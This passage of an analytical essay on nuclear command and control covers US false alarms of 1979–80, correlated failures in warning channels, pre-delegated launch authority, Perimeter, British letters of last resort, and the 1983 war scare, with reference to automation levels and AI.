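By then some forces had already moved. Ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, writes that nuclear bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes, so his account is probably more accurate on this point.

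### June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the minicomputer that prepared this message began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, differently for each post. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which is Brown's report to Carter.

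| Command post | What its display showed | What people there did |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200; after six minutes, 2,020 missiles attributed to the northern radars | Called NORAD; ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines within two minutes |
| Pentagon | Nothing for 12 minutes; then 200 missiles, and later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed | Convened a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
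| Alternate centre | Nothing | Helped to look for the source of the data |
| NORAD | Nothing | Checked the sensors and reported that there was no attack |

NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it showed nothing false, and the staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so the crews started their engines even though NORAD saw no missiles.

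Within minutes, all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different data. The posts were lucky to have the last clue, because a fault could have sent them all the same wrong number.

The duty officer at the Pentagon then called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under the procedures, however, such a conference prompted Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. People made the decisions at both sites, and each decision was reasonable given the local rules.

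Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The software it had installed to catch a repeat of the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms may also have been reported outside the conference system. The former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, wrote that a military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, the aide called to say it was a false alarm. Gates linked the call to the exercise data of November 1979. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a version of Kimball's article, does the same, but the version published by the Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because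 that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the reported total of 2,200 missiles seems to have come from the faulty chip. On either date, the aide's telephone was a link between the warning system and the president that no list of command posts would include.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They argued that "the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the false data, and they called starting the engines a prudent precaution. But auditors from GAO, the congressional watchdog, testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements can both be true, because nobody was about to launch a missile, but crews had begun to prepare for an attack that appeared only on some of the screens.

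In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have been much larger, and told his superiors so. From the leadership's position, Petrov was only helping with analysis, but at his own node he made a decision that determined what his superiors heard. Software that forwarded the report automatically would have removed his judgement without changing the leaders' formal authority.

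### When two warnings are really one

People resolved the American alarms by comparing sources. How much protection this gives depends on whether the sources can fail together.

Suppose that two warning channels each have a 0.001 chance of a false alarm in a given period. If the channels are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same period is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is once in a million periods. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's false alarms come from a component that they share, and that a fault in this component sets off both. The chance of a shared false alarm is 0.0001. The remaining 90% can still coincide by accident:

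0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001008

The channels now agree falsely about once in 10,000 periods, a hundred times as often as before. If a period is one day, the average time between false agreements falls from about 2,700 years to about 27. Each channel is no less reliable on its own, and the level of automation at every stage is unchanged.

Even if only one false alarm in a thousand comes from the shared component, the rate of false agreement doubles. A third channel doesn't help much if it depends on the same component, because one fault will set off all three. These numbers are invented, and real faults may affect channels only partly, but the example shows why a warning centre needs to know what its sources have in common before it counts them.

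The minicomputer that failed in June 1980 was a shared component, since it supplied the displays at SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate centre. The sensors' direct connections bypassed it, so officers could check the displays against the sensor data. Brown's temporary repair added one way to catch errors but removed another. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and every command centre, including NORAD, would then receive the same information. NORAD could now notice a false message itself, but the centres would no longer see conflicting numbers, which had been one of the clues that exposed the error.

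In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) expects AI to reduce false alarms by combining data from many radars and satellites. That may well reduce errors from individual sensors. But if one model interprets all the data, the model is a shared component, and the person who sees the result no longer has independent warnings from a satellite and a radar. Shanahan has a related worry that errors could spread between systems once militaries embed several AI models in connected platforms.

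### Can a complex organisation be safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In a complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see at the time, as when a line test turns into a report of 200 missiles. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to step in. SAC's instruction to start engines at any sign of attack coupled its bombers tightly to NORAD's computer.

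Perrow saw a dilemma for managers in this, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Hart and Goldwater found much the same difficulty. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had identified the data as false, and asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also wondered whether training struck the right balance between following checklists and using judgement.

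The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely agreed with it. He later described several ways extra safeguards can make a system less safe. The safeguards may share a cause of failure, as in the calculation above. People may check less carefully because they assume somebody else is checking. An organisation that feels well protected may also take greater risks.

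According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan complained that officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a mistaken tape when the problems lay in design and organisation. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO also pointed to broader causes, blaming poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's needs.

Sagan also argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Two events in March 1980 suggest that the first coincidence was plausible. On 6 March, test data entered the warning system as if they were real. Nine days later, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise, and one produced readings unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

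A more hopeful school of thought, high-reliability theory, grew out of research in the 1980s by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work at high speed with few accidents. They credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, people who check each other's work, and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it.

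NORAD's conduct in March 1980 fits their account rather well. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data went out as real on 6 March because someone had set a switch wrongly at a ground station in Australia. Officials disagreed about whether the operator there had made the mistake or had followed a wrong order. NORAD had told all participants about the test 72 hours in advance and kept them on an open voice line, so they recognised the error at once and no forces reacted. The precautions from the previous November had worked in that respect, but test data still entered the live system twice in two days.

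People in the warning system gave the right answer every time, but as with the eight reactor crews, a short run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures. If the 147 conferences on possible threats were comparable and independent, and none ended in a mistaken belief that an attack was under way, we could rule out only a failure rate above about 2%, at 95% confidence. For the four threat assessment conferences, the limit would be slightly over one half. High-reliability theory convincingly explains how officers caught these errors, but the record cannot show that they would catch nearly all of them.

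### Rating each node separately

A defender of the four-stage model can fairly object that Parasuraman and colleagues never offered it as a theory of organisations. A designer should therefore apply the model at each node, then combine the ratings into a design for the whole team, with more automation at some points than at others.

The best recent example is *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, which covers teams in which a person supervises several uncrewed naval boats. The paper applies an eight-level scale from NASA to four steps (*observe*, *orient*, *decide* and *act*) that resemble the four stages. It then presents "team design patterns", reusable templates that set out who does what.

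Two of the team's patterns each kept a single level of automation throughout. At level 4, the software proposes tasks and the person selects one. At level 6, the person sets goals and the software acts on its best option, which the person can override only after it has started. Two naval experts tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario with growing time pressure and had no clear favourite. The team then designed a mixed pattern. The software gathers and interprets data at level 6, though the operator can still look at unfiltered information, and it ranks possible actions at level 4. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but needs the operator's approval for dangerous actions. Two more experts evaluated this version.

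The mixed pattern improves on a single rating, but van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control, and that heavy automation in the early steps may lead them to rely on it too much. The evidence is also thin. Only four experts took part, two of them for the mixed pattern, and the team concedes that its claims still need a full evaluation.

The patterns are also inconsistent about approval. The overall pattern requires human approval before the software takes a dangerous action, but the more detailed interaction pattern also allows the action once a visible countdown has run out. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. If a small design team can confuse the two levels within one human-machine team, a large command is likely to confuse them between several.

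In the events of June 1980, rating SAC as a separate node would have shown that its duty officer made a decision, even though the president regarded SAC's activity as preparation. Separate ratings would not have revealed that NORAD couldn't see its own outgoing messages. They would also have changed little after the repairs, because nearly all of the repairs altered the connections between people and left the division of work between each person and machine as it was. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, added an alarm for outgoing attack messages and changed the format of the line test. Brown had voice circuits kept open between the centres.

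A team design can include such connections. The Dutch templates already cover the exchange of information, and someone drawing one for the four command posts might well have asked what would happen if SAC's screen disagreed with NORAD's. In that case, drawing the connections would have revealed the fault, and the levels of automation would have contributed little. Drawing every connection is also a large job. Four posts form six possible pairs, while the roughly 250 systems in today's NC3 form about 31,000. Most of those pairs have no direct link, but the designer has to find out which ones do.

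The model's defenders also reply that reliability was always one of its criteria, so a designer who takes it seriously should discover a shared component. That is true if the designer examines combinations of channels. In the calculation above, each channel has the same reliability with and without the shared component, so checking channels one at a time would not reveal it.

The stages still have some value for organisations. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command continue to judge whether an attack was happening and another manage the response, because the two jobs involve different considerations under extreme pressure. This division between commands is close to the model's boundary between analysis and decision. The senators admitted that the idea had received little or no formal study, but they found nobody who disagreed with it.

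Even a complete diagram of nodes, levels and links would show a duty officer at SAC deciding to start the bombers' engines on the night of 3 June. It would miss that his superiors had settled what he should do long before the first false missile appeared on his screen.

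## Where is the decision when authority was delegated in advance?

Under his standing orders in June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to judge whether his screen showed an attack, but not whether alerting the bomber crews was wise. Governments have made similar arrangements for the use of nuclear weapons. In *pre-delegation*, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if stated conditions hold.

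### Choosing before the facts are known

Pre-delegation reverses the order of the four-stage model and puts the choice first. At an earlier time, t₀, the leader fixes a rule, r, which assigns to every situation the set of actions that subordinates may take. At a later time, t₁, a subordinate judges that the situation is s and takes an action, a, from that set:

t₀: leader fixes r

t₁: subordinate judges s, then takes some a in r(s)

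How much of the decision remains at t₁ depends on how many actions the set contains. For the SAC officer, r(any indication of attack) = {alert the crews}. Once he had judged the situation, he had nothing left to choose, so he was responsible only for the analysis stage and for passing on the order. If the set is {launch, do not launch}, the subordinate still has to decide whether to launch but no longer needs permission.

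Two officers with the same screens and telephones would get the same ratings at t₁, even if one must launch when the conditions hold and the other only may. But analysis matters more under a "must" rule, because an officer who thinks a launch would be pointless can prevent it only by disobeying or by finding that the conditions do not hold.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for air defence. In May 1957 he issued a broader authorisation. Officials spent about three years turning it into instructions for a few senior commanders, including the heads of SAC and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the situations the instructions covered: a submarine launching missiles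 at the United States, an attack on a major US force, a major assault on foreign territory where such a force was stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. As Burr points out, if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

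Eisenhower worked hard on the wording. He wanted to prevent anybody from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he sent the deputy defence secretary to make sure the commanders were of "one mind" about it. He had good reason, since the wording might be his only influence on their judgement at t₁.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* set out what SAC's commander was to do if a nuclear attack on the United States had been authenticated and he had no means of contacting the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed the action itself from the public text. An earlier draft authorisation, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft), limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. If the commander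 takes the computer's place, this matches level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then always informs the human.

Declassified files suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Notes of an October 1968 White House meeting describe a later version that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even a conventional one. Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. These changes may have mattered more than any new equipment at the command posts, but they would not have changed any of the posts' ratings in the four-stage model.

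### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that a strike on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, so they developed a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a command centre could order retaliation without a direct command from the supreme commander if he had given preliminary authorisation, equipment had confirmed that contact with him was lost, and sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Perimeter's rockets could then fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order for 20 to 50 minutes.

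David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, gave a similar list of conditions in an interview that Daily Kos (2009) published. He described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground, working through a checklist. The conditions are not fully independent, because one nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could both register on the sensors and cut the lines to the Kremlin.

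The main dispute is whether the system needed those officers. Blair (1993), a former US missile launch officer, wrote that it enabled thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. But Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, said in an interview the same year that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it. According to the interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which is based on notes, he said the trigger "was never realized". *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed an automatic version. According to its notes, however, there is almost no public information, and another work by Blair is a main source. The evidence favours a system that included people,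 but no public document settles the question.

The four-stage model clears up some of the confusion here. Silo missiles could respond to the rockets' signal without help from their local crews, so action implementation could be automatic even if officers in the bunker had to start the process. In that arrangement, "automatic launch" accurately describes action implementation but not decision selection.

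The rejected design also shows why the boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters. It was at level 6 because, once a leader had activated it, the system would have launched unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners worried that the order to stop might not work.

The sources leave unclear whether the duty officers could refuse. Hoffman said they were "empowered" to launch, which suggests permission, but they may have been ordered to. If so, their rule allowed only one action, and they were left with only the analysis stage.

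### Letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officers of the country's nuclear missile submarines. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on British NC3, explains in *United Kingdom* that a commander opens the letter only if he concludes that a devastating strike may have destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. Before opening it, he must complete a long, multi-step procedure. In peacetime the missiles have no targets set and need several days' notice to fire, so the arrangement does not require a decision in ten minutes.

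The commander can listen for broadcasts but cannot radio for instructions without risking detection. Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes an account in which one of the final tests, which takes several days, is whether the BBC's *Today* programme has gone off the air.

According to Forces News, the prime minister's letter to a submarine captain can contain one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the US or Australian forces if possible. Only the prime minister who wrote the letter knows which instruction it contains. In July 2026, Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for records of the options (*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, 2026). The ministry found none, and its earlier replies indicate that nobody keeps the old letters.

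Because the order is secret, the commander has to judge whether the condition holds before he knows what will follow. That stops him from bending the facts to suit an order he likes or dislikes, but it also means he can't match the standard of proof to the seriousness of a mistake. A mistake would be embarrassing if the order is to sail to Australia and catastrophic if it is to retaliate. The only sensible course is to assume the order is to retaliate and demand very strong evidence, which may be why the procedure is so long.

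After the commander opens the letter, his role depends on its instructions. An order to retaliate leaves him only action implementation, while an instruction to use his own judgement leaves him the entire decision. Gower adds that British missiles have no permissive action links (locks that need an outside code) and that each submarine sails with all the information required for a launch. The crew can therefore refuse to fire, and no remote lock would stop them from firing.

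According to Westminster Brief, the defence minister Luke Pollard told the House of Commons that only the prime minister can authorise the firing of British nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the letters only if the authorisation can come from a prime minister who may have died days before the weapons are fired.

### Prepared options

A president who chooses from the book of war plans in the satchel has not delegated any authority. But if the best response is not in the book and there is no time to write another plan, keeping a human in the loop at the moment of choice will not make that response available.

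Richard Nixon received a briefing on the US war plan a week after he took office in 1969. Hoffman recounts in *Four Minutes to Armageddon* that Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger later said, "It didn't fill him with enthusiasm." In 1974 Nixon signed a directive that told planners to write more limited options. He could refuse any plan in a crisis, but changing the options in the war plan took years of staff work.

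Even a single option can be controversial. William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, wanted to remove the option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was under way. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors ignored his advice.

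The table compares the four arrangements at the moment of use.

| Arrangement | Who judges the conditions | Who can still refuse | Stage that a rating would assign to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | Senior commander | The commander, where the instructions only permitted use | Analysis and decision selection |
| Perimeter | Sensors and duty officers | Possibly the duty officers | Analysis, and decision selection if they were free to refuse |
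| Letter of last resort | Submarine commander | The commander and crew, physically if not legally | Analysis, and decision selection only if the letter leaves it to him |
| Prepared options | Warning staff and the president | The president | Decision selection, from a list that others wrote |

### Why leaders delegate

Delegation addresses the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Bruce Blair argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the American command system was more vulnerable than the weapons it controlled, so an enemy who could paralyse it might not need to destroy the missiles. Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), compared the president's command post to a safety catch that holds back other triggers. On that view, destroying the post may release the weapons instead of preventing their use, and this risk should discourage an enemy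 from attacking it.

Delegation raises the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between *assertive* control, in which leaders keep tight control of the weapons, and *delegative* control, in which commanders can act without the leaders. He expected states to delegate when their forces or leaders were vulnerable to a sudden attack, and to keep tighter control when they distrusted their own officers. Eisenhower trusted his commanders, but a loyal officer who believed a false report could still use the weapons by mistake.

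A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p₀ be the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack in some period without delegation, p₁ the chance with it, and m the extra chance that delegation leads to a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Ignoring overlaps, delegation makes nuclear war less likely only if:

p₀ − p₁ > m

Suppose delegation halves the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch. The total risk rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to 0.06%. Nobody can measure either probability well, so people who agree on the logic can still disagree about whether delegation reduces the risk.

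All the benefit in this formula comes before t₁, from the enemy's belief that retaliation will follow. If the attack happens anyway, deterrence has failed, and the person authorized to retaliate may see no point in killing millions more people. A leader who wants the enemy to believe the threat therefore has a reason to remove that person's freedom to refuse.

### Giving the rule to a machine

Experiments can partly answer whether an adversary would find such a threat more convincing. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three experiments on this question in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form, the weapons stayed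 under human control, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's warning sensors detected the NATO action.

In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought nuclear use likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The next table shows the effect of adding automation to the explicit threat.

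| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

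The 2023 wording included a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. The effect on willingness to back down was then no longer statistically significant among the public, though it appeared among the politicians.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant but the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think it much more likely to end in a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates or expected voters to accept retreat more readily when a machine was involved. The sample was small, and each politician saw both threats, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

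The scenario also tested the automated threat under favorable conditions, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, an adversary might suspect a bluff or a hidden override, since an automatic launch system can look identical from outside to one that waits for a person.

The results are therefore moderate evidence that automation can help a government coerce others, though Schwartz and Horowitz say they are not recommending it. But they identify a motive that the four-stage model's design criteria leave out. A government may want to remove a person's ability to intervene in order to make a threat believable, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues treated the loss of that ability as a drawback.

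### Plays agreed in advance

A defender of the model can reply that the same line of research already covers delegation. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, one of the model's inventors, proposed in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) that operators direct machines much as a coach directs a team. The operator and the machine share a set of *plays*, or agreed ways of reaching a goal. An operator supervising several drones might call a play for searching an area, specify the route in detail or leave it to the software, and step in as events unfold.

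This answers much of the objection. A play is a choice made partly in advance, and it lets the operator delegate a whole task, with limits, instead of picking one fixed level of automation. The president's book of war plans resembles a set of plays. Switching on Perimeter during a crisis resembles using one, as long as the leader is still alive and can switch it off.

The comparison with a coach fails when the leader who delegated the authority can no longer intervene. A coach calls a play after looking at the field and can call another if it fails, but a British prime minister writes the letter without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left, and may not be there to correct it. Losing contact also has a different effect than it does with drones, which designers commonly program to do something safe, such as flying home, if the radio link is lost. Under Eisenhower's instructions,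 Perimeter and the British letters, losing contact with the leader is one of the conditions that releases the authority to use nuclear weapons.

Some safeguards keep the delegator, or a replacement, involved for longer. The authority Eisenhower delegated lapsed when communications returned, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* warned that manned forces might be recalled before they reached their targets. During a crisis, a British prime minister can nominate deputies to take over if he or she dies. Gower notes, however, that nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch, so a deputy who regains contact after that point cannot stop it.

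Miller and Parasuraman's approach therefore works for delegation under supervision, and designers could extend it by writing an expiry date or a safe default into each play. For a rule that takes effect because its author has gone silent, designers would also need to record who wrote it, when it lapses, and whether the person who finds its conditions met may choose not to act.

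## What happens when the outputs of the chain change its inputs?

The four-stage model runs from information to action and stops there. In a crisis that lasts for days or months, though, each action changes the information that arrives next. A *feedback loop* is an arrangement in which a system's output changes its own later input. Nuclear command has at least three:

- In a *collection loop*, analysts suspect something and direct sensors and sources to look for it. Whatever the sources report then strengthens or weakens the suspicion.
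- In an *internal alert loop*, one command post raises its readiness, and a second post treats the change as evidence of danger and raises its own. The first post may then take the second's alert as confirmation.
- In a *rival loop*, one state takes precautions, and another state's warning system registers them as a threat. The second state takes precautions of its own, which the first state detects.

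The false data of June 1980 travelled one way, from NORAD's computer to the other command posts. In a loop, an error can return to its source and look like independent evidence. Shanahan fears that AI will make this more likely, because people under stress may trust machines too much and let errors grow into "tightly coupled feedback loops". This is a prediction, but the early 1980s provide a historical case of the collection and rival loops, although historians disagree about how strong they were.

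### Searching for signs of an attack

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that the United States was building the means to destroy their nuclear forces in a surprise attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had a programme called RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") that combined reports from spies abroad with a computer model.

Two detailed accounts of RYaN differ sharply. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) is a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. The board conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials and concluded that the Soviet fear was genuine. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Miles used archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was still a research project in 1983.

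In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its overseas posts preliminary instructions and a list of signs to look for. According to Miles, the programme's planners considered political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic signs. These signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

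Most of these things also happen for innocent reasons, so a long list will produce alarming reports even in a quiet week. The planners settled on 292 signs in 1986. Suppose each had a 1% chance of appearing in a given capital in a given week by coincidence. A post that watched for all of them would find about three a week with no attack in preparation:

292 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

Ten such posts would find about 29. If headquarters doubled the number of posts, it would receive twice as many reports, and anyone who judged the danger by the number of reports would think the danger had doubled.

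Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, wrote that the posts had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Although the level of automation at their node was zero, this rule removed the officers' judgement from the process, much as software that forwarded everything would have done.

American agencies may also have supplied some of the alarming material. The FBI told the advisory board that some US-controlled double agents had passed on information about military programmes that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. If KGB officers had asked those agents for signs of an attack, their requests helped prompt the information they received.

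The questions were themselves evidence of Soviet fear. From 1982, the FBI noticed Soviet spies paying more attention to US military plans. But the board found that nobody had connected what double agents learned about such shifts to the national warning system's list of key indicators.

### An index with a built-in assumption

According to the advisory board, the KGB developed its computer model in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. About 200 employees supplied the data. The model had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War.

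The model fixed the United States' score at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. The experts regarded 70 as a comfortable margin, 60 as safe and 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, reportedly received results once a month.

Because the score was relative, it could fall without any change in Soviet forces. If Soviet power was half of American power, the score was 50. A 10% increase in American power would then lower it to about 45:

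50 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 45.5

This could make the index part of a feedback loop between rivals. NATO decided to put Pershing II missiles in Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershings would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. They assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach the city. Meanwhile, the Soviet navy was shortening its launch times. Before 1980 a submarine on duty had four hours to launch after receiving an order, but by some point between 1982 and 1985 it could launch within 20 minutes. A rival could see such a change as preparation for war, although American intelligence agencies at the time mostly dismissed that interpretation of Soviet behaviour.

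The KGB's analysts assumed that decisive superiority might tempt the United States to attack. They therefore treated a low score on the index as a sign of danger whatever American leaders intended, and no score could have shown that the assumption was wrong.

It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the index. In a partly censored passage, the advisory board mentioned a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40, but the censors removed the words that would show whose claim this was. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model. It suggested that a scientific-looking number may have appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

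Miles argues that the programme could not have driven policy in 1983 because intelligence officials did not yet trust it. A month before the exercise that supposedly caused the crisis, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, later called RYaN a waste of time. Miles's evidence is stronger on this point, since it includes the services' own records from 1983, while the board relied heavily on sources it could not name. The two accounts may also describe different parts of the programme, since the model of relative power may have been running before the system for combining spies' reports.

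The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. The reporting rules made such a cycle possible, but it could only have happened if leaders believed the reports, and the public evidence that they did is weak.

RYaN would have looked reassuring under the four-stage model, because people gathered the information, a computer did much of the analysis, and the Politburo kept every decision. The model's ratings would not have shown that fear of an attack had determined what those people were looking for.

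### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was the last part of Autumn Forge, a larger series of manoeuvres. In the scenario, NATO used nuclear weapons after Soviet forces invaded Western Europe.

Several features of the 1983 NATO exercises could have looked like real preparations for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during Autumn Forge, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and messages that moved imaginary forces up to general alert. Some aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

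According to the advisory board's findings, which Jones and colleagues summarise, Soviet forces reacted by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier exercises. They also suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them.

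A NATO alert would have been the next step in a rival loop. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet activity but decided not to raise the readiness of Western forces. The advisory board found that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

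Information about the reaction also travelled slowly. Jones and colleagues write that the US Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt in Soviet flights until a week after it began, when the exercise was ending. Many American officials also told the board that they could not match their own side's secret military activity with Soviet moves that might be responses to it, so even when they could see the Soviet alert, they could not easily tell whether their side had caused it.

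In 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The board objected to the agencies' method as well as their answer. It wanted analysts to weigh each explanation twice, by how likely it was and by how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was only a 20% chance that the fear was real, that wrongly dismissing it would cost 100 units of harm, and that wrongly taking it seriously would cost 5:

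expected harm of dismissing the fear = 0.2 × 100 = 20

expected harm of taking it seriously = 0.8 × 5 = 4

On these invented numbers, planners should make their exercises less provocative even though the fear is probably not real. The calculation multiplies probability by harm, as Parasuraman and colleagues did for automation, but applies this to how the other side interprets one's actions.

### How close did war come?

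The board wrote that the United States may have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues regard the board's review as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because its staff had access to all the American intelligence files. Soviet documents give this view some support. The National Security Archive (2018) published papers including a speech by Yuri Andropov, who chaired the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union. It concluded that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of the 1983 exercises.

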